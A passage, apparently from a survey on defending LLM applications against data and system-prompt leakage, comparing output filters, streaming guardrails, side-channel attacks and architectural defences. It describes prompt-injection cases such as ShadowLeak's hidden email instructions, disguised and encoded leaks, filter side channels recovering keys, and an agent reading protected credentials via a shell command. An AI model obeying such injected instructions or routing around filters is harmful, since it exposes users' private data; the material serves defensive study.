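A false positive rate of 1% is not unusually bad. The detector by Nayan and colleagues reached 3.4% in its worst test, which would mean about 34,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

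The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless response in 10,500, for half the alarms in this example to be real. An exact search for long random keys can achieve that rate, but similarity scores and statistical tests are unlikely to.

The problem is often hard to see in test results because test sets contain so many leaks. In Feng and Stiller's collection, 24% of the replies leaked the code, and even then barely half of the shape detector's alarms were real. Leaks are more common during an attack, so a larger share of alarms are real. If one response in 100 leaks, the filter in the example raises 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm from an account that keeps probing therefore deserves more attention than one from an ordinary customer.

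A company can run a fast check first and send only the flagged responses to a slower one. If a judge with the same error rates reviewed the 10,094 alarms, about 90 real ones and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless reply that resembles the system prompt could trigger both.

The right response to an alarm depends on these numbers too. Blocking 10,000 good replies to stop 95 leaks may be worthwhile if each leak exposes a medical record, but not if each reveals a £25 credit. A false alarm does less damage if it leads to redacting one phrase or writing a new reply instead of blocking the reply entirely.

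### Streaming and delay

When a chatbot streams its reply piece by piece, as Copilot did in the SearchLeak attack, the application can't take back words that the user has already read. Unless the filter holds some text in a buffer and checks it before release, part of a leak will get through.

The amount of text a filter must hold back depends on its method. An exact search for a 40-character key needs to hold back only the last 39 characters, and it can release them sooner if they don't match the start of a key. A check for five-word runs needs to hold back four words. Users would hardly notice either delay. A judge or a similarity score needs at least a full sentence, and sometimes the whole reply.

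AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two guardrail modes that developers can choose between in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. In the default, synchronous mode, the guardrail scans each piece of the response before the user sees it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the user gets the text immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds a problem, the guardrail blocks the rest of the response, but the user may already have seen the offending part. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, so it is a poor choice for an application that needs to hide phone numbers.

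Developers can also change how often the check runs. The default interval is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), and a longer one means fewer checks and larger pieces of text.

NVIDIA's guardrail software has a different default. According to the *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it sends each 200-token piece to the user before checking it. A developer has to change a setting to make the check come first. With a model that writes 100 tokens per second, the user would then wait two seconds for the first piece to fill, plus the time the check takes, before seeing anything.

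Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous piece, so the filter can recognise a sentence that crosses the boundary. But the user has already received those 50 tokens. If a neighbour's phone number starts in one piece and ends in the next, the first few digits reach the user even with the safer setting. To prevent this, the filter would have to hold back the end of each piece until it had checked the next one.

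PromptKeeper can also check a partial reply, with a slightly stricter cutoff because it tests the text repeatedly. Once PromptKeeper detects a leak, the model continues from the same point with the dummy prompt. The user sees no interruption, but has already received anything that leaked before detection.

With background checks, a lot of text can appear before the filter catches a leak. In *Content streaming*, which covers a similar choice in Azure's filters for harmful content, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation and recommends that applications using this mode remove the text from the screen when the warning arrives. A thousand characters can hold Maya's neighbour's name, number and address several times over, and removing them won't help if Maya has already read them or another program has saved the stream.

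## How well do output filters work, and what do they miss?

An output filter can stop almost every word-for-word leak of a secret it has stored, but is much less reliable when a response conveys the same information in another form. In the strongest result in favour of filters, Deep and colleagues ran an automated attacker against nine defences and recorded no leaks through the filter.

### Nine defences against an adaptive attacker

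The target was a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets (a login token, a database ID and an escalation code), five ordinary instructions and a name for the bot. The attacker was another language model, working on the assumption that the prompt might contain credentials but without access to their values. It sent ten requests per round, and a program scored the replies. For the next round, the attacker rewrote its five most successful requests, adapted others to the chatbot's replies, and tried whichever of its roughly 40 general strategies it had used least. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the built-in safety filters off, so that the experiment tested only the added defences.

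Each secret in a reply added 0.30 to the score, the bot's name added 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words added 0.05. A reply with all three secrets would reach 0.90, which the researchers treated as a critical leak.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot has only its ordinary instructions | Full disclosure in round 9 |
| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a second model check each request | Critical leak in round 39 |
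| Security rules | The prompt forbids disclosure | Critical leak in round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | Critical leak in round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The prompt ranks its own text above the user's | Critical leak in round 247 |
| Sandwich | The prompt has security rules at both its start and its end | Critical leak in round 277 |
| Everything except the output filter | All the measures above together | Fragments in 23 of 5,000 attempts |
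| Output filter | Application code blocks replies that contain pieces of the prompt | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| Everything, with the output filter | All the measures together | No leaks in 500 rounds |

Short tests would have made several of these defences look sound. After 25 rounds, the sandwich defence had leaked in 0.4% of attempts and never scored above 0.05, but by round 277 it had scored 0.95. Scores typically stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped in a single round. Deep and colleagues warn that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can badly overestimate a defence.

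They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. The five they tested separately did, but the combination without an output filter held up much better. Its worst score was 0.10, and leaking a single secret word for word would have scored 0.30, so no secret leaked that way in 5,000 attempts. Adding the filter to that combination stopped only fragments, such as the bot's name or a phrase or two. The filter's main advantage was that it did as well alone as the whole stack did.

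The researchers then ran the filter three times alone and three times in the full combination, with 500 rounds per run, and again nothing leaked. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attempts, although six runs of 5,000 attempts would make 30,000.

They also tested three commercial models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 both reached the maximum score of 1.00 in ten rounds, leaking in 20% and 49% of attempts respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, 0.90, and leaked in 23% of attempts. All three leaked every secret. The speeds are hard to compare because each model attacked itself, so Claude may have resisted better or been a less capable or less willing attacker.

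### What the zero measured

The filter and the scoring program in this experiment looked for nearly the same thing. The filter blocked replies that contained pieces of the system prompt, and the scorer searched for secrets, the bot's name and copied phrases, which all come from that prompt. A reply that got past the filter would therefore score zero almost automatically, even if it paraphrased every instruction or revealed a secret in disguised form.

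The attacker had the same limitation because it chose which requests to develop by their scores, and with the filter in place every score was zero. If a request had produced a disguised secret, the attacker would have had no signal to pursue it. The scorer also could not count attacks, described in the paper, that extracted information from changes in how the chatbot refused, without the chatbot writing the secret.

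Deep and colleagues acknowledge that substring matching misses reworded and encoded text, and they suggest adding a check of meaning. They did not test attacks that build up over several messages. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends testing with tools like Swept AI's. This commercial interest is a reason to consider the paper's advice separately from its counts, though not to doubt the counts.

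The filter allowed no word-for-word leaks in 15,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but the attacker kept reworking earlier requests. The filter's success with exact text is still plausible, because a string search is designed to find exact matches. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found something similar with a fixed set of attacks on a layered system, where a text-pattern filter accounted for the blocking and the model's own safety training added nothing measurable.

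The experiment also didn't measure how much the filter hinders honest users, because it included no harmless conversations. No reply that passed the filter contained the bot's name, since the name alone would have scored 0.10, so a customer who asked the bot its name might have got no answer.

Nayan and colleagues use a better method for scoring leaks, comparing the text an attacker recovers with the real prompt in four ways: substring match, exact match, shared word sequences and similarity of meaning. This would make it easy to spot a filter that blocks verbatim leaks but misses reworded ones.

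### Earlier tests of copying filters

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested their five-word filter with a scorer that could recognise disguised leaks. The filter cut the success rate of their ordinary extraction requests to zero on the three models they report, including GPT-4.

They then had the models disguise the text in ways the attacker could reverse. The table shows the average share of prompts they recovered almost completely.

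| Model | No filter | Filter, disguised text |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

All the models had the same filter, so the difference came from the models. Alpaca was too weak to follow the instructions for disguising its output. The largest model usually managed the simpler of two disguises, but none of the three models could carry out the harder one, a basic cipher. Zhang and colleagues predicted that filters would become less effective as models became more capable.

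Later results only partly support this. In 2026, Sahu and colleagues tested models that could all produce the requested encodings, yet requests for Base64 mostly failed to extract their system prompts. Inability is no longer the main obstacle to a disguised leak, but models may still refuse to write one.

Word matching can also miss undisguised leaks from newer models, as it did when GPT-5-mini paraphrased its prompt in Jawad and Brunel's tests. A five-word filter would have caught any short quotations that their 90% overlap test missed, but not a thorough paraphrase.

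In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter to stop a model from repeating memorised training text. It checked each token as the model generated it. If the next token would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data, the model had to choose a different one. To make the check fast, they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. An index of the runs that appeared at least ten times took up 1.6 gigabytes, for a training set of about 800 gigabytes.

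The filter greatly reduced copying, but some replies were still close copies. When the filter blocked a token, the model could substitute a synonym, a misspelling or different punctuation, then continue the memorised passage. A person would have recognised the result as copied, even though no ten consecutive tokens matched.

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant that had an option to block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Asking for a slightly different coding style was enough to make Copilot reproduce a famous function with the variables renamed. Sometimes the model changed capitals or spaces without being asked, which also got suggestions past the filter, so programmers could receive copied code even if they weren't trying to evade it.

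### False alarms in guardrail comparisons

A filter that blocks every response prevents all leaks, so a leak rate means little without a false positive rate. Several comparisons of guardrails, the ready-made filters that companies add to language models, count false positives. But they mostly test whether a guardrail recognises a harmful request, which is a different task from finding confidential data in a reply.

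Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* examines the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms for both kinds of error, but its subject is harmful content. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* also tested requests, with extreme results. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every request as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every one as harmless. A developer would notice either fault within minutes, so these results probably reflect the settings more than the products' best performance. They do show why a single score can mislead. Wavestone ranked the products by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

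F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A filter that flags everything is useless, but it can still get a mediocre F1 score. If half the test requests are attacks, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, for an F1 of 67%.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives more realistic figures. Llama Guard, a Meta model that screens conversations, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless requests (1.83%). Two other detectors rejected one and three, but their rules were more permissive and they also let more attacks through, so they weren't better overall.

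For leaks, *The Model's Tell* (2026) compares ways to detect an extraction attempt from the model's own token probabilities. With the model GLM-5.2, a simple average of these signals ranked a random attack above a random harmless request 88% of the time. At the threshold the researchers set, the average flagged 29.5% of the harmless requests. Their own detector, LeakGauge, ranked the pairs correctly 99% of the time, but the number of false alarms also depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

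*Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass information to one another, reports the most encouraging result for checks of meaning. Alongside exact matching, the researchers used a judge that labelled each output as an exact leak, a paraphrase, a hint at the category of the secret, or no leak. They fixed the judge's threshold using human-labelled examples before looking at the new outputs. In the setting they checked, the judge found 97.8% of the leaks from GPT-5-mini and 94.9% of those from a DeepSeek model, and more than 97% of the outputs it flagged were leaks.

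A much smaller share of the judge's alarms would be correct in a live product, where leaks are rarer. If half the outputs in the test leaked, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, if one reply in 10,000 leaked, only about 0.3% of the judge's alarms would be real. The researchers used the judge to measure leaks in an experiment, where a few errors do little damage, and they treat neither the judge nor the exact matcher as ground truth.

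Filters that replace suspicious replies, as PromptKeeper does, can also make answers worse. A company choosing a filter would need to measure on its own traffic the share of leaks caught, the share of harmless replies flagged, and how much worse the answers became.

### Information split over several replies

A filter that checks each reply separately can miss a system prompt leaked in fragments, and its blocking rule determines how large each fragment can be. If the filter blocks any five consecutive words from the prompt, an attacker has to extract the text in pieces of four words or fewer. If it blocks only replies that contain more than 20% of the prompt, an attacker can extract the whole text in six replies, each containing a different sixth.

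A developer can close part of this gap by measuring overlap across the whole session. The filter records which runs of words the user has already received and counts them together with those in the new reply. This works for copied text within one session, but the count starts from zero in each new account a person opens.

Checking replies for copied text does not catch leaks that contain none. Suppose someone wants to know the largest credit a lamp shop's assistant may offer, and guesses that it is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 32. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each answer can halve the remaining possibilities. Every reply could be just "yes" or "no", and no filter that reads only replies could connect them with the credit rule.

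*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes this argument about dangerous knowledge, which people can often assemble from individually harmless answers. It concludes that tests should measure what an attacker can infer from all the replies combined, and that proper defences will inevitably make a model less useful to honest users. In the shop's case, the assistant would have to refuse all questions about credits, including those from customers entitled to one.

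Checking the whole conversation helps, but according to *HE-Guardrail*, guardrails that do this are still substantially vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, especially when the attacker adapts.

### Secrets in unrelated replies

Output2prompt showed that ordinary replies can reveal the gist of a system prompt. Two years later, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues recovered exact secrets from replies unrelated to those secrets (*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, 2026).

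Researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an instruction not to reveal it. They then asked the model for lists of ten random even numbers and threw away every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. This filter is stricter than most real ones, and a person reading the remaining lists would have found nothing suspicious.

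The PIN still left a trace, because everything in the context slightly changes the probability of each token the model writes. To find that trace, an attacker runs a copy of the model, puts a candidate PIN s into the prompt and calculates how likely the observed lists would have been:

score(s) = Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ log Pr(token t of list i | prompt with PIN s, earlier tokens)

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in list i. The candidate with the highest score is the best guess. One list gives only weak evidence, but with about 20 lists per PIN, the researchers correctly identified 24 of 50 PINs, each with 10,000 possible values. The right PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of the 50, which could be enough to open an account that locks after five failed attempts.

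The attacker needs the model's weights and a close approximation of the rest of the prompt, and another company's model is a poor substitute. The replies also have to vary. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and the method did no better than chance at identifying it. In small checks on two other models, the method recovered one of six PINs on the first and none of six on the second. A shop that uses a closed commercial model therefore faces little risk from this method at present, but many companies now build on models whose weights anyone can download.

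No filter that searches for text could have caught these leaks, because the lists contained no prompt text to match. Stronger instructions helped somewhat. In a simpler test, where the attacker had to pick the right prompt out of five from a single list, a warning about leakage audits cut the success rate from 79.2% to 44.0%, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. Adding random noise to the probabilities of number tokens also reduced prompt recovery in a small trial, but made the text slightly worse.

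### When a blocked reply confirms a guess

A blocked reply can confirm a guess about a short secret, as the test of PromptKeeper with an email assistant showed. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used the same weakness to recover long private keys one piece at a time.

Some filters stop a model from repeating its training data by blocking passages on a list. An attacker can use such a filter to find out whether a particular passage is on the list. The attacker writes a request that makes the passage by far the most likely continuation. If the model produces the passage, it isn't on the list, and if the model doesn't, the filter almost certainly blocked it.

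In one study's main experiment, researchers added 1,000 private keys to the list of strings blocked by a filter for GPT-Neo, an older open model. The attacker knew only the standard header of a private key file and extended it one token at a time, keeping each guess that the filter blocked. This recovered about 90% of the keys and took an average of roughly 340,000 requests per key. The model had not been trained on the keys, so the leak came from the filter.

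So many requests would stand out in the logs of most services, and the experiment was a simulation. But Debenedetti and colleagues also tried the idea on Copilot. They tested successive changes to a public software project to see which ones Copilot's filter blocked. From the results, they inferred that GitHub had probably stopped collecting training code in October 2021.

The danger is greatest when a filter reacts to partial matches. Consider a 16-character code made from 36 possible letters and digits. If the filter blocks only the complete code, an attacker has to guess all of it at once, and there are

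36¹⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴

possibilities. If the filter also reacts to each correct beginning, the attacker can test one character at a time and needs at most 16 × 36 = 576 guesses. On the other hand, a filter that blocks only the complete code will pass a reply containing 15 of its 16 characters. A reasonable compromise is to react only to fragments that are already too long to guess, and to limit how often one user can trigger the filter.

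Rewriting a reply doesn't necessarily hide that it matched protected text. The filters in this study replaced a forbidden token with another instead of refusing, but the attacker noticed that the expected text was missing. It works better if the filter also checks the request because, as Feng and Stiller point out, a check of the output alone can't determine whether the protected text came from the user. If the filter lets a reply repeat whatever the user has just typed, right and wrong guesses look the same, but the filter must also stop the model from adding that a guess was correct.

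### What the theorems prove

Two groups have proved that some kinds of output filtering can't work in general. Their proofs depend on assumptions that don't hold for every leak.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge what a response means. They assume that the model can apply any reversible rewriting rule a user gives it, and that the user may know a rule the filter doesn't. They also require the filter to treat a disguised text as forbidden whenever the original is forbidden and the recipient can undo the disguise. Under these conditions, the set P of permitted responses has only two possible values:

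P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

That is, the filter must block everything or allow everything, where Σⁿ stands for all responses up to the maximum length n.

Suppose the lamp shop permits "Your lamp arrives on Thursday" and forbids "Complain twice and get £25". Some rule swaps these two sentences. A user who knows that rule can read the delivery message as the credit offer, so the filter has to forbid the delivery message too. The same argument applies to any other permitted sentence.

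This proves that no filter can establish with certainty that a response is harmless, but not that disguised leaks are common. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models often fail to follow complicated rules, as Alpaca did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, though a model that can run code could follow many more. They suggest checking for fixed patterns instead of meaning, because a program can always determine whether a pattern is present, but disguised text could still pass. For stronger protection, an application can send only responses from an approved list, which would suit a delivery tracker but not a general assistant.

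*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can be solved only by a long calculation. Under this assumption, the paper proves that for every language model M there is another model M′, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of M, even if the filter may run for longer than the model.

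The theorem shows that such a model and such a standard of harm exist, but not that any product contains them. A business that rents a reputable model faces more ordinary problems. The theorem also concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to determine.

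A filter can block exact copies of a known secret. It checks each response for the secret, delivers the response if the secret is absent, and otherwise sends a fixed message that doesn't contain it. No delivered response then contains an exact copy, whatever the model wrote or the attacker asked. Feng and Stiller describe this as a structural guarantee. It holds only if every response passes through the filter and the filter's code is correct.

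Testing alone cannot give the same guarantee. Feng and Stiller prove that it is co-NP-complete in general to certify that no permitted prompt makes a model leak, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. They also ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set on 48 combinations of a model and a planted secret, and 30 of the combinations leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who picked 256 of the prompts at random would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those 30. Where only one prompt caused a leak, the tester would need 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it.

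The guarantee is most useful for passwords and access keys, because an attacker needs every character and a paraphrase won't work. The model can get a key past the filter only by encoding it, splitting it up or leaking it statistically. Confidential instructions don't have this protection, because an attacker can use any rewording that keeps the meaning.

Exact matching also catches leaks that nobody is trying to disguise. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested AI agents that handled protected records and found that 5 of 220 replies to ordinary requests revealed a protected value that the request had not asked for. All five came from one open-weight system, and a filter with those values on file could have stopped any that were repeated unchanged. Of the 219 replies to attacks, 56 leaked a protected value. The model had received the values in all 439 trials, including those on three set-ups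 where no attack caused a leak, so a clean output did not mean that the data had been kept from the model.

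## What has to protect the system when the filter fails?

Some leaks will get past any filter, so the rest of the application has to limit the damage. OWASP's 2026 list, as Invicti quotes it, advises developers to assume that somebody will fool the model and to build the system around it so that "nothing important breaks". Developers can do this by giving the model less to leak, fewer ways to send data out and less power to act on what it reads.

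### Secrets and records the model never receives

OWASP advises developers to move keys and passwords out of the system prompt and into systems that the model doesn't directly access. A model that never receives a password can't leak it. In the invented lamp shop, the model would request an order lookup and supply only the order number. The application's own code would add the access key, call the delivery company and return the order's status. An attacker who extracted the whole context would find the tool's description but no key.

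The tool also has to keep the key out of its results and error messages. Chen and colleagues found carelessly written skills that printed tokens into the context, and some software includes the whole failed request in its error messages.

Hiding the key prevents its theft but not its misuse. A model that has read hostile instructions can still call the tool to fetch another customer's order, so the tool must check whether the current customer may see it. It should take the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't change. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the mistake of connecting a tool meant to read one user's documents through a privileged account with access to everyone's files. If the tool connected with the user's own permissions, the document store would reject requests for anyone else's files. OWASP recommends that the receiving system check every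 such request against the security policy instead of relying on the model to determine what is allowed.

Searches need the same check, like the permission condition that Arceo and Narsing added to theirs.

Some confidential text has to reach the model, because the model can't follow an instruction it hasn't received. But the application can often withhold that text until the model needs it. The lamp shop could have its order system count complaints and add the £25 offer to the context only when a customer qualifies. The assistant then couldn't reveal the offer to other customers, however many questions they asked, because the offer wouldn't be in its context.

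### Generated code in a sandbox

A sandbox runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer. The program gets a temporary folder and limits on time and memory, but no access to the application's keys, other files or the network unless its task requires them. If the filter passes harmful code, that code can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

The restrictions have to cover the whole environment. Developers often keep credentials in files that they exclude from version control, and the default settings of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, barred the model from opening those files. Willison describes a PromptArmor demonstration in which the model failed to open such a file with the file-reading tools and used a shell command instead. A rule in the operating system could have blocked both the tools and the command.

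The accounts that the code uses also need limits, just as a chatbot's database account does. For coding agents, Willison recommends using credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

### ShadowLeak and limits on outgoing traffic

These measures are necessary with agents because an agent can send data out before it shows anyone a response. The security company Radware (2025) demonstrated this with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The researchers sent a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, it followed the instructions by putting private data into a web address and requesting that address. According to SecurityWeek, the agent made the request from OpenAI's cloud, not from the user's device.

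A filter on the agent's final answer would have acted too late. A Content Security Policy would not have helped either, because it governs the user's browser, which never made the request. A check on the agent's tool calls could have caught the leak, but only OpenAI could have run one. Radware adds that business customers had almost no chance of detecting the theft, since nothing crossed their networks.

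Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI notified Radware of it on September 3. After the patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add data to them. In September, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around the fix. The hostile email supplied ready-made addresses, which ChatGPT used to spell out the data, as in the attack on Claude's web-fetching tool. OpenAI fixed this second flaw in mid-December.

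A stricter control is to stop the agent from contacting outside servers at all. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting under which ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It became available for personal accounts in June. Users who turn it on lose live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connections to other services and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

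Willison (2026) approves of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because its restrictions are fixed and no AI system has to judge each request, and infers that the default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. Even in Lockdown Mode, hostile instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can reach the model and make its answer wrong.

Many agents need some network access, but developers can limit them to an allowlist of domains. Such a list has the same weakness for agents as for images. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could by default contact only a few domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. PromptArmor showed that hostile instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests. An allowlist therefore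 has to restrict the account as well as the domain for any service that holds many customers' accounts.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a test for agent designs. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The table applies the test to four designs.

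| Design | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot that reads only the shop's public pages | No | No | Yes, through links |
| Lamp shop's assistant as first described | Yes, orders | Yes, delivery notes | Yes, images from any server |
| The same assistant with fixed links and no outside images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deep Research connected to an inbox | Yes, email | Yes, email and web pages | Yes, web requests |

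Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. An email assistant needs access to email, and a research tool needs to read strangers' pages, but few people would miss an assistant's ability to load images from unknown servers. Most of the companies whose products Willison lists as vulnerable fixed them by closing the route through which data could leave.

The test is harder to apply when users assemble their own agents. Someone might connect one tool that reads private files, another that reads public web pages and a third that sends messages. The combination can fail the test even if each tool is safe by itself. A single tool can also fail, as GitHub's official connector for AI agents did, because it could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

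The trifecta concerns theft by a third party. It doesn't cover a customer who extracts the system prompt, because the reply itself delivers the prompt to the attacker. It also doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong files, which can happen without any outside communication.

### Labels that block an action

An agent whose job is to send email can't give up outside communication. Information-flow control is a more selective restriction, in which software labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that uses this method. A planner is the part of an agent that manages the model's requests to use tools.

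One label records integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Another records confidentiality, which is either public (L) or secret (H). When data with different labels mixes, the result takes the more restrictive one:

T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

Here ⊔ means "combined with". A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and only people on every list may read data combined from several sources. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

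Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email, from an outsider, contains instructions to forward private mail to the outsider's address. With a basic planner, the steps are as follows:

1. The user's request enters the context with a trusted label.
2. The agent reads the inbox, and the software labels the outsider's email untrusted.
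3. The email joins the context, which makes the whole context untrusted.
4. The model asks to send mail to the outsider.
5. The policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, finds that the request comes from an untrusted context and blocks it.

This process does not depend on detecting the attack. However, a strict policy would also block the summary to the manager, because it comes from the same context.

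FIDES can avoid this by keeping the emails out of the planner's context. It stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. A second model, which has no tools, can read the emails and write the summary into another variable. The planner then issues a tool call to send that variable to the manager, whose address came from the user. The hostile email may still distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient.

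Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies FIDES and CaMeL, another 2025 design, as implementations of the pattern because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. FIDES modifies the pattern by hiding only data that would change the context's label.

Hidden data limits what an agent can do. A planner that never looks inside its variables can complete only data-independent tasks, which the same actions solve whatever the data says. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is d, and D is the set of all possible data, a task is data-independent when

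⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

Moving a file to another folder meets this condition, but completing today's tasks from a to-do list does not, because the agent's next steps depend on what the tasks are. For such cases, FIDES has the second model answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can let it reach the planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes prompt injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES, so the security came from the checks. The hidden variables let FIDES complete more tasks with the checks on. It completed 8% more than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model.

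With the checks off, FIDES's extra steps reduced its usefulness by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. This figure excludes the effect of tasks that a policy would block, so it understates how much usefulness a company loses by turning the checks on.

The formal guarantee covers only data that moves directly from one place to another, though Costa and colleagues say this is enough to stop most practical injections. An observer might still infer something from which actions the agent takes. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct and on the user, model, system prompt and tool descriptions being trustworthy. FIDES treats the system prompt as public, so it doesn't try to keep it confidential. If the chat window loads outside images, the application has to check the final answer too.

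### Monitoring a whole conversation

Unlike FIDES, which treats the user as trusted, AdvGuard is designed to detect users who try to extract the system prompt over many messages. The detector, by Nayan and colleagues (October 2026), links similar messages within a session. It first scores each message separately, then classifies the pattern of links only in unusually large groups. It reads only the user's messages, not the replies or the system prompt, and adds an average of 33 milliseconds per message.

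In tests by Nayan and colleagues, AdvGuard's recall was at least 91% and its false positive rate at most 3.4%. They also ran it against two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, that adjusted their requests after each response. The table shows the results of these attacks for Qwen2.5, one of four open models. "Copied" is the share of attempts in which the attacker's reconstruction contained the whole prompt, and "similarity" is how close the reconstruction was to the prompt in meaning, where 1 is identical.

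| Defence | PLeak, copied | PLeak, similarity | LeakAgent, copied | LeakAgent, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 91% | 0.94 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Output filter that removes prompt text | 29% | 0.61 | 33% | 0.63 |
| Obscured version of the prompt | 1% | 0.22 | 14% | 0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 0.22 | 3% | 0.21 |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 0.21 | 9% | 0.25 |

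The output filter did much worse here than in the experiment by Deep and colleagues, where nothing leaked. The filters differed, and Nayan and colleagues scored what the attacker had reconstructed, which can include text that the model output in another form.

AdvGuard did about as well as PromptKeeper without needing the model's probabilities. But it starts analyzing links between messages only after 30 related ones, so only its check on single messages can catch a short attack. In one set of tests on real conversations, that check alone found 69% of the attack messages. AdvGuard also doesn't cover attacks that arrive only through documents or tools, so it would have missed EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, where the user's own messages were harmless.

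### Asking a person first

For irreversible actions, such as a payment or a public post, the application can ask a person to confirm. In OWASP's example of an assistant that writes social media posts, the approval step belongs in the tool that publishes them, where the model cannot skip it.

People are poor at reviewing an agent's actions when they are asked often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier that checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

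The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that an application should ask for approval only for the few actions that matter. Users in ordinary sessions rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do read some requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

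### Filtering or redesign

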